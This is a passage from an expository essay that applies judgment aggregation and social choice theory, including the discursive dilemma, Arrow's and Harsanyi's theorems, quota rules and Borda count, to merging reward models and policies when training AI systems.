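That reading of "if and only if" is debatable. A member who rejects the university's rule probably means that it is a bad standard, which is compatible with thinking that this candidate is a poor teacher and should not get tenure. Dietrich and List (2007) point out in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* that, read this way, rejecting the university's rule is consistent with any view of the facts. The unanimity rule then gives consistent results again. Either everyone accepts the university's rule, as in the case where it is fixed, or the committee rejects it and any combination of the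 other answers is consistent.

This matters for overseers of an AI system who disagree both about whether an action meets the criteria and about how to combine them. If they vote only on yes-or-no questions, the theorems apply directly to their votes. The theorems do not cover how the trained system then behaves.

### Rankings, policies and sums of rewards

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, the best-known impossibility result about voting, is a special case. It arises when the agenda contains "x is better than y" for every pair of options and a set of judgments counts as consistent if it fits some ranking. Endriss gives the classic example, in which Ann ranks three options a, b, c, Bob ranks them c, a, b, and Chloé ranks them b, c, a. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so the majority judgments form a cycle, which is a minimal inconsistent set with three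 members.

This agenda is totally blocked and meets the even-number condition. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, use this to derive Arrow's result for rankings without ties. With three or more options, if the group always produces a ranking, follows unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair using only the individual rankings of that pair, then the group's ranking always matches that of one particular person, the dictator.

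Arrow's theorem applies directly to votes over trained policies if stakeholders may rank three or more of them in any order. It does not apply to linear or log-linear pooling, which combine probabilities without ranking the policies.

A weighted sum of rewards, by contrast, accepts any reward functions and always returns a reward function. With equal weights it treats stakeholders alike, and it applies the same formula to every response, using only the rewards for that response. It therefore satisfies close analogues of all four of List and Pettit's conditions at once. Arrow's theorem does not apply either, because a sum uses how strongly each stakeholder prefers one response to another, which a ranking leaves out. However, summing requires one stakeholder's rewards to be comparable with another's.

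The conflict returns if a non-linear rule connects the numbers, as when each overseer's overall score is the product of their scores on the two criteria. If the group averages every score, the average overall score generally won't equal the product of the average criterion scores. List and Puppe mention more general work by Pauly and van Hees, who found impossibility theorems for judgments with more than two degrees of acceptance, and by Claussen and Røisland (2005), who found that the dilemma still arises when committees judge economic quantities. Neither result is about learned rewards, so the link to training is an analogy except in worked cases like the overseers'.

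### What the two procedures give up

The premise-based procedure violates independence on the conclusion. Suppose member 2 comes to reject the candidate's teaching and member 3 her research, so that both now reject both premises. The votes on tenure are still one in favour and two against. But a majority now rejects each premise, so the procedure refuses the tenure it previously granted.

The conclusion-based procedure satisfies independence because it ignores votes on the premises, but it violates completeness. List (2002) observes in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that neither this procedure nor the premise-based one is systematic, since each treats premises differently from conclusions.

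Similarly, an assistant that follows the majority of three separately trained policies produces no combined judgment on whether an action is lawful. If a user or regulator asks why it refused, the reason may differ from policy to policy.

List and Pettit describe other ways to avoid the impossibility, each of which weakens one condition. A group can relax anonymity, for instance by letting a chair decide only when the members' votes conflict. List and Pettit reject letting the group accept contradictions, or accept premises while ignoring what follows from them, because such judgments could hardly guide action.

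### Supermajority quotas

A group can demand more than a simple majority. Let $n$ be the number of people, $m$ the number of votes a proposition needs, and $z$ the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set on the agenda. Dietrich and List prove that the group never contradicts itself if and only if

$$m > n - \frac{n}{z}.$$

The sufficiency half is a counting argument. Suppose the group accepted all $z$ members of a minimal inconsistent set. Together they would have at least $zm$ votes, which is more than $n(z-1)$. The average person would then have accepted more than $z-1$ of the $z$ propositions, so somebody must have accepted all of them. That person would be inconsistent, which the theory rules out. (Smaller contradictions fail for the same reason.)

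If the connection rule is fixed, the committee's largest minimal inconsistent set is "good teaching, good research, no tenure", so $z = 3$ and a proposition needs more than two thirds of the votes. If members also vote on the connection rule, the set includes that rule too, so $z = 4$ and a proposition needs more than three quarters of the votes.

| Number of people | Votes needed, connection rule fixed | Votes needed, connection rule open |
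|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 30 | 21 | 23 |
| 101 | 68 | 76 |

The drawback is that many questions go undecided. Suppose that in a committee of 30, with the rule fixed, 21 members approve the teaching, 21 approve the research, and only 12 approve both. The committee accepts both premises, but tenure has 12 votes for and 18 against. The committee therefore neither grants nor refuses tenure, even though the answer follows from the premises it has accepted. Dietrich and List show that when $z$ is 3 or more, only a unanimity requirement prevents such gaps.

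The counterpart for votes over policies has been proved. If each stakeholder ranks $k$ policies without ties, and one policy beats another only with more than $n - n/k$ votes, the results cannot form a cycle. Craven (1971) and Ferejohn and Grether (1974) proved this result, which Dietrich and List derive from their own theorem. With 12 stakeholders and 4 policies, a policy needs 10 votes to beat another. Once there are as many policies as stakeholders, the formula requires unanimity, so it helps only if someone first draws up a shortlist. Weighted sums of rewards have no real counterpart, because they compare every pair of responses and leave none undecided.

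*Collective Constitutional AI* used a 72% cut-off to choose principles, which was close to a quota, though not intended as one. If every participant had judged every statement consistently, this cut-off would have ruled out contradictions among any three chosen principles. Ruling them out among four would have required a cut-off above 75%. The guarantee is hypothetical because the average participant cast only about 38 votes and the researchers estimated the rest.

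### Views that line up

Another way to avoid the impossibility result is to give up universal domain and hope that people disagree in an orderly way. List calls a set of opinions unidimensionally aligned if the people can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. A committee of five might line up like this, from strict to lenient.

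| | Member A | Member B | Member C | Member D | Member E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at teaching? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Good at research? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deserves tenure? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The majority accepts the teaching and rejects the research and tenure, as member C does. This happens because, in a line of odd length, the person in the middle is on the majority side of every question, so the group's judgments are consistent if that person's are. List proves that, on aligned opinions, majority voting is the only anonymous and systematic rule that gives rational results, except that it leaves ties undecided in groups of even size.

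The original committee cannot line up. Member 3 is alone in rejecting the teaching, member 2 is alone on the research, and member 1 is alone on tenure. Each of the three would therefore have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends.

The drawback is that nobody can guarantee alignment in advance. List and Pettit mention discussion as a way to bring views together, but they also cite doubts about whether it does. *Majority voting on restricted domains* (Dietrich and List, 2010) gives several weaker conditions that can suffice. One of them, which Endriss explains, is that every minimal inconsistent set with more than one member contains two propositions that no individual accepts together. Any two majorities share at least one person, so the group cannot accept both propositions either.

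Single-peakedness, a close relative of alignment, carries over to policies, and in one narrow case this can be proved. Suppose stakeholders vote on how to mix two finished language-model policies, $\lambda \pi_1 + (1-\lambda)\pi_2$. As $\lambda$ rises, each stakeholder's average reward changes in a straight line while the KL penalty curves upward, so reward minus penalty has a single peak for every stakeholder. Duncan Black's median voter theorem of 1948 then applies. With an odd number of stakeholders, the median of their favourite values of $\lambda$ beats any other value in a majority vote. With three or more policies, stakeholders have to choose more than one weight, and the argument no longer works. For merging rewards, the result is only an analogy, because a weighted sum follows the average stakeholder rather than the median one.

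### The closest consistent result

A group can also use a distance-based rule, which chooses the consistent and complete judgment set that disagrees least with the members' judgments. These rules usually measure disagreement by counting the questions on which two judgment sets differ. With the connection rule fixed, the original committee has four consistent and complete sets to choose from.

| Teaching, research, tenure | Disagreements with member 1 | With member 2 | With member 3 | Total |
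|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Three candidates tie, one for tenure and two against, so the rule does not settle the case. How the agenda is written can also change the result. If the committee answers two differently worded versions of the tenure question, the total for "yes, yes, yes" rises to 6, while the totals for the other two tied candidates rise only to 5. Since the lowest total wins, tenure now loses even though nobody has changed their opinion.

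Distance-based rules give up independence, because the answer on each question depends on the votes on the other questions. They are also slow on large agendas. Endriss reports that computing the result is at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems, for which no fast general method is known.

Policy merging has an exact mathematical counterpart. As with DeepSeek's student model, the log-linear pool minimises the weighted sum of KL distances to the separate policies. Reversing the direction of the distance gives the linear pool:

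$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi) = \text{constant} - \sum_y \Big(\sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y)\Big) \log \pi(y),$$

which is smallest when $\pi$ equals the weighted average. Merging rewards fits the same pattern, since a weighted average minimises the weighted sum of squared gaps to the individual rewards. These are proofs about distances. The comparison with committees is looser, because every pooled policy is a valid policy and there are no inconsistent candidates to exclude.

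Log-linear pooling also lacks a form of independence, because the probability it gives a response depends on how each policy divides the remaining probability among the other responses. In the earlier example, two policies each gave the middle response a probability of 0.20, and the log-linear pool gave it 0.53. If both policies had split the remaining probability evenly between the other two responses, the pool would have given the middle response 0.20. Linear pooling gives it 0.20 in both cases.

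### Taking questions in order

Under a sequential rule, the group considers the propositions one at a time. It votes on each unless its earlier answers already imply an answer, which it then accepts. The premise-based procedure is the special case in which the premises come first. The results are always consistent, but they can depend on the order of the propositions. With majority voting and the connection rule fixed, the original committee has three possible outcomes.

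| Order | Decided by vote | Derived |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching, research, tenure | Good teaching, good research | Tenure |
| Teaching, tenure, research | Good teaching, no tenure | Poor research |
| Research, tenure, teaching | Good research, no tenure | Poor teaching |

Dietrich and List give a more disturbing example. A government must judge whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to take action against it, and whether action is justified if and only if the country has the weapons. If the government decides these questions in one order, it concludes that there are no weapons and so takes no action. In another order, it starts with a majority for action and infers from this that the weapons exist.

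Whoever sets the order can therefore influence the result, and Dietrich and List show that voters can also gain by misreporting. *The Condorcet set* shows that the result of sequential majority voting depends on the order whenever voting on every issue separately produces a contradiction. With a quota above $n - n/z$, two orders can no longer give opposite answers to a question, though one may leave open a question that the other settles.

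Training on several rewards in sequence looks similar, but in the idealised case the order drops out. Suppose developers first train on $r_1$, then make the resulting policy the new reference and train on $r_2$ with the same penalty strength. Applying the formula for the best policy twice gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_1(x,y)/\beta}\, e^{\,r_2(x,y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,(r_1(x,y)+r_2(x,y))/\beta}.$$

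Training on $r_1$ and then on $r_2$ gives the same policy as training once on $r_1 + r_2$, so the order of the stages does not matter. The proof assumes that each stage reaches its exact optimum and penalises distance from the model produced by the previous stage. If developers keep penalising distance from the original model, the optimum of the last stage depends only on the last reward, so the order does matter.

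The result of merging finished policies one at a time can also depend on the order. If developers pool two policies with equal weights and then pool the result equally with a third, the third gets half the total weight and the others a quarter each. Giving the third policy a weight of one third in the second step removes the effect for both linear and log-linear pooling. Order dependence is harder to remove from strict priorities, which most closely resemble a committee whose early votes bind its later ones. A system that maximises safety and uses helpfulness only to break ties may choose a different response from one with the priorities reversed, and no choice of weights makes the two orders equivalent in general.

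## What adding rewards assumes

A weighted sum of rewards always gives consistent preferences, but so does the product of the rewards, or the lowest of them. The main argument for the sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved that a group must use a weighted sum if it accepts a few conditions about risk. Neither his theorem nor the rewards themselves determine the weights. Ordinary reward learning avoids choosing weights only because it effectively counts votes instead of adding rewards.

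### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered preferences over lotteries, meaning options whose outcome depends on chance. The theorem, which Mongin (1994) states compactly, has three conditions:

- Each stakeholder's preferences obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The stakeholder can rank all lotteries without cycles, no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another, and mixing the same third lottery into two options does not change which is better. Anyone with such preferences behaves as if maximising the average of some utility function $u_i$.
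- The group's preferences obey the same axioms, with a utility function $U$.
- If every stakeholder is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that

$$U = \sum_i a_i u_i + b.$$

The proof first shows that $U$ depends only on the list of individual utilities. This follows from the third condition, because if each stakeholder gets the same utility from two lotteries, both lotteries have the same $U$. Mixing two lotteries in some proportion mixes each stakeholder's utility and $U$ in that proportion. Only a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant behaves this way for all mixtures.

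The argument applies well to policies, because choosing between two policies at random gives each stakeholder the average of the two policies' values to them, weighted by the probability of each policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves an analogous theorem for reinforcement learning and uses it to show that no single reward function can express strict priorities between rewards, except in degenerate cases such as two rewards that always agree. Strict priorities violate the second axiom in the first list. For example, if safety has strict priority over helpfulness, no gain in helpfulness can make up for even the slightest loss of safety.

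Indifference alone allows zero or negative weights. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that positive weights need a further axiom, under which the group's value rises with the individual values. The second condition also prevents the group from caring about how benefits are spread. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the other half. An equal-weight sum treats them as equally good. Multiplying the utilities favours the first, by 4 to 3 if there are two people, but a group that ranks lotteries by such a product breaks the axioms.

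The theorem also assumes that stakeholders agree on probabilities. Suppose two people share an AI agent that can do only one of two jobs, and each values their own job at 1 and the other's at 0. They disagree about a forecast, and each is 90% sure of being right. If the agent tosses a coin to choose the job, each expects 0.5. If they bet on the forecast and the agent does the winner's job, each expects 0.9, so both prefer the bet. An agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum has no reason to choose the bet, because with unequal weights it always does the same person's job, and with equal weights the two jobs score the same. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) proves more generally that when beliefs differ, the best policy for the stakeholders shifts priority over time towards those whose predictions fit what the agent observes.

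Differences in patience cause a similar difficulty. If one stakeholder multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay and another by 0.5, weights that start equal become about 19 to 1 after five steps. A merged reward that depends only on the current situation and action cannot reflect that change.

### The missing unit

Even if the conditions hold, the theorem does not imply that everyone should count equally. Choices between lotteries determine a person's utility function except for its zero point and unit. Doubling $u_i$ and halving $a_i$ leaves the group's ranking unchanged, so equal weights have no definite meaning until someone chooses the unit for each person's utility.

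This is close to what *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls the standard objection, a phrase from the philosopher John Broome. The theorem adds up numbers that describe choices under risk, and it may not support utilitarianism unless those numbers also measure well-being. Amartya Sen made this kind of criticism in the 1970s and 1980s. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply that the theorem does yield a weighted utilitarian sum if the utilitarian ranking of riskless options extends to lotteries in a way that obeys Harsanyi's conditions. Their reply still doesn't give a developer a unit for comparing two reward models.

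The theorem is nevertheless the usual technical argument for aggregating preferences in AI alignment, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). The paper argues that people often misapply the theorem, and that even someone who accepts Harsanyi's ideal may do better in practice with non-utilitarian rules.

A small example shows how much depends on the unit. Two stakeholders score three responses to one prompt.

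| Response | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 | Sum | Sum if stakeholder 2's rewards double | Sum after normalising each to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 1.2 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1.0 |

Without a KL penalty, stakeholder 2's own best policy always gives response C, whether or not stakeholder 2's rewards double. But doubling them switches the merged policy from A to B. A developer couldn't tell from stakeholder 2's behaviour which version of the rewards is correct.

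With a KL penalty, doubling a reward does change the stakeholder's own policy. It has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the policy favours the same response more strongly. For example, if two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, their rewards differ by one point, and $\beta = 1$, doubling the reward raises the better one's probability from 73% to 88%.

The unit of a learned reward reflects how consistently a person chooses, which is perhaps not what people want it to measure. In the Bradley–Terry model, a larger gap between two responses' rewards means that the person picks the better response more reliably. A gap of 4.6 points, for example, means they pick it 99% of the time. If developers fit a separate reward model to each stakeholder and add the results, people who choose more consistently get more weight. A careful annotator with mild preferences can therefore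 outweigh a hasty one who cares a great deal.

### Normalising to the range 0 to 1

A common repair is to rescale each stakeholder's rewards so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1. Alamdari and colleagues do this for whole policies. If $m_i$ and $M_i$ are the lowest and highest values that any policy achieves for stakeholder $i$, the rescaled reward is

$$\tilde R_i(s,a) = \frac{R_i(s,a) - m_i}{M_i - m_i}.$$

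Doubling a reward function, or adding a constant to it, now has no effect. In the table, response B wins either way. In exchange, the developer assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally to everyone. Someone who barely cares which response wins counts as much as someone whose health depends on it. (A completely indifferent stakeholder has no range to rescale and drops out.)

The range also depends on which options count. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, discuss an example by David Pearce in which a planner chooses between two options for five children. Under the first, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the planner normalises over these two options only, the first wins by 4 to 1, because normalising over two options always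 turns rewards into a majority vote. If the planner also counts conceivable outcomes in which one of the other children dies, the extra toy counts for almost nothing on each child's scale, and the second option wins.

Peitler and Schlag show that this choice has a precise counterpart in the axioms. They ask for a group preference that obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, respects unanimous preferences and treats people alike. They also consider two restrictions on information: the result may not depend on preferences over unavailable options, and it may not change when some available options disappear. No rule satisfies all five requirements. Relaxing the last one in a particular way leaves exactly one rule, the sum of utilities normalised over the available options. Relaxing the fourth instead leaves the sum normalised over all conceivable options. (Both results need at least $2n+4$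 conceivable options for $n$ people.)

Normalising over the available options means that adding an option can change which of the others wins. Add a response D to the table, worth −30 to stakeholder 1 and 2 to stakeholder 2. Stakeholder 1's scale now extends down to −30, so the normalised differences between A, B and C shrink. Their totals become 1.0, 1.5 and 1.75, with 0.4 for D, and the winner changes from B to C. Stakeholder 1 has lost influence over the choice between the original three responses by strongly disliking a fourth that nobody will choose. Normalising over all conceivable responses avoids the switch, but someone has to decide which responses are conceivable, and for a language model that could be any text.

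Other normalisations are possible. In their transplant study, Zilberstein and colleagues describe each person's priorities by a list of weights, which they scale either to sum to 1 or to have length 1 as a vector. The two versions express the same preferences for one person, but can give different results when several people's weights are added together. If one person cares equally about two goals and another cares only about the first, the ratio of the combined weights is 3 to 1 under the first method and about 2.4 to 1 under the second.

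### The vote inside reward learning

Developers who use the standard pipeline skip these steps and fit one reward model to all the annotators' pooled comparisons, without estimating each annotator's rewards. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a version of the underlying equation in a 1929 paper on tournament results.

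For a fixed prompt, let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$. The Borda score of $y$ is its average win rate against a randomly drawn candidate:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big],$$

where a comparison of $y$ with itself counts as half a win. If annotators always choose according to a fixed ranking, this is equivalent to giving each response a point for every response ranked below it.

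The theorem assumes that the comparison data reveal $P$ for every pair, and that the model can give each response any score it likes. Fitting then minimises

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big], \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

At the minimum, a small change in any one score makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

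$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big] = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a response has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score. This theorem applies directly to learned rewards, without an analogy to committees, but only in an idealised case. A real reward model scores all responses through shared parameters, so it can even reverse a unanimous preference.

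A Borda winner can lose a direct vote. In the following case from Siththaranjan and colleagues, each annotator always picks the response with the higher personal reward.

| Share of annotators | Reward for a | Reward for b | Reward for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average reward | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda score | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Response a beats b 60% of the time and has more than twice b's average reward, but b has the highest Borda score because it beats c 90% of the time. Solving the equation gives fitted rewards of about 1.03 for a, 1.17 for b and 0 for c. The reward model therefore predicts that b beats a 54% of the time, but the true rate is 40%. If the reference policy gives all three responses equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy outputs b about 81% of the time.

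One argument for b is that nobody ranks it last, while 40% of annotators rank a last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, though critics think it rewards blandness. Halpern and colleagues also report that many developers first replace the comparison shares with the majority's choice for each pair. Although this looks like data cleaning, it changes the voting rule. The fit then ranks responses by how many head-to-head votes they win, which would put a first.

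Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count ranks responses the same way as the average reward if annotators' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, under a mild extra condition. This assumption is plausible when annotators differ because of random errors, but less so when they belong to groups with opposed interests. In the paper's example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well-off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The reward model learns to favor responses that leave the grants out, although the few students who need them lose far more than the others gain.

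The voters in this vote can be criteria instead of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on a mix of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without labels showing which criterion each used. They tested it on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. The model preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness. They also trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each response, with a wide range indicating disagreement. Judging responses by the low end of that range lowered the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary mixed model.

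### What comparisons leave out

No fitting method can, in general, recover the average reward from comparisons, because they record who prefers what but not by how much. Another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues has two possible populations, and response a is worth 0 to everyone in both.

| | b's reward for half the people | b's reward for the other half | Average for b | Share preferring b |
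|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Population 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

The average is higher for b in the first population and for a in the second, but the comparison data are identical. Any method that uses only comparisons must give the same answer for both populations, so it is wrong about one of them.

Noisy choices do not solve the problem. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) assumes that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model and proves that the error in estimating the average reward can be arbitrarily large. In two populations from the paper's construction, b wins two thirds of the comparisons. Everyone in the first puts b ahead of a by 0.69 points. In the second, half the people put b ahead by 6.9 points and the rest put a ahead by 0.69, so b's average lead is 3.1.

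These results apply only to pooled comparisons, and people could tell a developer more than those comparisons reveal. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting numerical ratings by least squares recovers the average, but using ratings raises the question of units again. Halpern and colleagues describe work in which, under certain structural assumptions, two comparisons from each annotator instead of one are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. Response times can also carry some information about strength of preference. Developers who have only pooled comparisons can still limit the welfare they might lose, but they cannot be sure of finding the best response.

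### Near-duplicate responses

Because a Borda score is an average over candidates, it depends on which candidates are in the data. Procaccia and colleagues give an example with three groups of annotators, who make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population and whose choices are slightly noisy. Response a beats b with 64% of the votes, b beats c with 64%, and c beats a with 55%.

| Response | Borda score | Borda score after adding a copy of c |
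|---|---|---|
| a | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| c | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Copying c makes its contests count twice, which helps b and hurts a. The reward model's top-ranked option changes from a to b, although the copy adds no information about anyone's preferences. Adding up known rewards avoids this problem because a copy of c gets the same total as c.

Exact copies are easy to remove, but language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Procaccia and colleagues tested the effect of near-duplicates with one prompt, "Describe Paris", using a language model to write the descriptions and to play three types of annotator. In the original data, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions about art did. The test shows that the problem can occur, but it used only one prompt and simulated annotators, so it doesn't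 show how often the problem occurs.

Their remedy is to weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-duplicates share the weight that one response would have had. They prove that this keeps the learned reward stable, and the Paris rewards barely changed when they used it. However, someone has to choose how to measure similarity between responses. Two answers that differ by the word "not" may be close in one measure and far apart in another.

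### A ranking without cycles

Any single reward function gives each response a number, so if it ranks a above b and b above c, it also ranks a above c. In the terms of judgment aggregation, its judgments of the form "x is better than y" are always consistent with each other. This is true of weighted sums, Borda count and even a badly fitted reward model.

Borda count achieves this by giving up independence. In the 60–30–10 example, the reward model would rank a above b if c were not a candidate, so the order of a and b depends on votes about a third response. A weighted sum of known rewards keeps independence, but it requires units that comparisons do not provide.

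When majority preferences form a cycle, every ranking contradicts at least one of them. The annotators' preferences in the near-duplicate example form such a cycle. Before the copying, the learned reward ranks the responses a, b, c, which contradicts the 55% who prefer c to a. Afterwards it ranks them b, a, c, which also contradicts the 64% who prefer a to b. The reward model's scores don't reveal these conflicts, because they look the same as scores from a population whose majorities all agree with the ranking.

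If equal numbers of annotators rank the responses as Ann, Bob and Chloé did, the majority preferences form a perfectly balanced cycle. Every response then has a Borda score of one half, and the fitted rewards are all equal. Training leaves the reference policy unchanged, just as it would if nobody had a preference. A few extra annotators who share one of these rankings can break the tie, and with a weak KL penalty the trained policy may give their favourite almost every time.

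## When the merged result contradicts everyone

In the tenure example, the premise-based procedure overruled two of the three committee members. With a third premise, it can overrule everyone. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring, 2005) describes three judges in a negligence case. The defendant owes damages if and only if he had a duty to take care, behaved negligently and thereby caused the damage. Each judge thinks a different one of these conditions fails.

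| | Duty of care? | Negligent? | Caused the damage? | Owes damages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Premise-based procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three judges would refuse damages, but each condition passes two to one, so a court that votes on the premises awards them. This violates the unanimity condition, also called the Pareto condition, which says that if every stakeholder prefers one option to another, the merged result should too. Under majority voting, this can't happen with only two premises, because any two majorities share at least one person, who accepts both premises and therefore the conclusion. With three premises, there may be no one who belongs to all three majorities.

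Learned rewards can also violate the condition, but for a different reason. Even when every annotator prefers one response to another, a reward model can score the preferred response lower, because fitting a simple model means trading off some comparisons against others.

### Which rules allow a reversal

The judges could avoid the problem by requiring larger majorities. Nehring shows that if the conclusion requires all of $K$ premises, a unanimous "no" on the conclusion always stands as long as each premise needs more than $1 - 1/K$ of the votes to pass. With three premises, that means more than two thirds. If all three then pass, at least one person accepts them all, by the same counting argument as for supermajority quotas. Ruling out every contradiction between premises and conclusion requires more than three quarters.

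Higher thresholds stop working when the connection rule is more complex. Suppose an AI assistant may take an action if and only if the action meets at least two of four criteria.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | At least two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Overseer 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overseer 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
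| Premise-based procedure | Yes | No | No | No | No |

In this case every overseer would let the assistant act, but the procedure stops it. Counting a criterion as met whenever a single overseer votes for it would fix this case but cause the opposite error in another. If each overseer thought the action met just one criterion, and each named a different one, the group would count three criteria as met and the assistant would act against everyone's judgment.

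Nehring proves that for some rules, no choice of thresholds works. If a rule has four or more premises and the form "at least $L$ of $K$", where $L$ is neither 1 nor $K$, any method that settles each premise separately will sometimes reverse a unanimous verdict, unless one person dictates the result. The same is true of any rule with five or more premises in which no single premise is necessary or sufficient. The theorem assumes that extra support never hurts a premise and that accepting another premise never counts against the conclusion. Rules that add premises one at a time with "and" or "or" do have workable thresholds, but these can be very high. For one such rule with six premises, Nehring calculates that some premise needs a 90% majority for one of its two answers.

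Dividing the premises among experts makes reversals easier. Suppose a lawyer alone decides whether copying a competitor's reviews is lawful, and a product manager alone decides whether it serves the user. The lawyer thinks it is lawful but useless, and the manager thinks it is useful but illegal. Both would refuse the request, but the assistant copies the reviews because each expert approves the premise they were assigned. Nehring takes this pattern from Dietrich and List and proves that it can occur whenever two premises have separate groups of experts. The result applies directly to yes-or-no panels, so developers should expect such reversals if they recruit different annotators for each criterion and require an action to pass every one.

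Replacing votes with probabilities doesn't remove the problem either. In another of Nehring's examples, two investors share the profits of a project that succeeds only if two independent events both occur. Success pays back ten times the stake, so the project is worth funding if its chance of success is above 10%.

| | First event | Second event | Both | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor 1 | 90% | 10% | 9% | No |
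| Investor 2 | 10% | 90% | 9% | No |
| Average each event, then multiply | 50% | 50% | 25% | Yes |

The reversal comes from multiplying after averaging. Adding up overall rewards can't cause it, because if every stakeholder's reward is higher for one response than for another, any weighted sum of those rewards with positive weights is also higher for that response.

A group can also stop treating the premises separately. Nehring describes a "maxmin" rule, which chooses the consistent set of answers whose least popular answer has the most supporters. This rule never overrides a unanimous answer, because the opposite answer has no supporters, while every answer in any judge's own set has at least one. However, votes on one premise can change the verdict on another. In an example with seven judges, two change their minds about the duty of care, and the group's finding on negligence flips although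 nobody has changed their view of negligence.

### Whether unanimity should bind

People who care only about outcomes have an obvious complaint about a procedure that picks an outcome they all reject. Nehring finds this complaint strong when the group decides in its own interest. Both investors expect to lose money, so telling them to invest because the "group" puts the chance at 25% would treat their beliefs as mistakes. Nehring objects to this kind of paternalism because people can disagree about probabilities without anyone being irrational, and because even irrational people have a right to make mistakes with their own money.

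The complaint is weaker if the same two people are trustees investing for a child. Their preferences then don't count in themselves, and their judgments matter only as information. Nehring argues that if the evidence about the two events is separate, it should not matter which combination of opinions each person holds.

Suppose that in the negligence case two judges had accepted all three conditions and the third had rejected all three. Each condition would still have passed two to one, but a majority would have favoured damages. Someone who thinks the totals contain all the relevant evidence has to decide this case and the original alike, while someone who thinks unanimity binds has to decide them differently. Nehring accepts an odd consequence of the first view, which is that a single trustee with either investor's beliefs should turn the project down, but the two of them together should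 fund it.

For an AI system, the answer depends partly on whose interests are at stake. If three people share an assistant and none of them wants it to send a message from their joint account, the assistant has no good reason to send it. Nehring's argument gives the premise-based verdict more support when three overseers judge actions on behalf of the public. But the argument assumes that the overseers have finished discussing the case and that their judgments on different criteria rest on separate evidence, and evidence about whether an action is safe often also bears on whether it is lawful. When acting wrongly would do more harm than refusing wrongly, a unanimous refusal seems a good reason to pause, however the overseers voted on the criteria.

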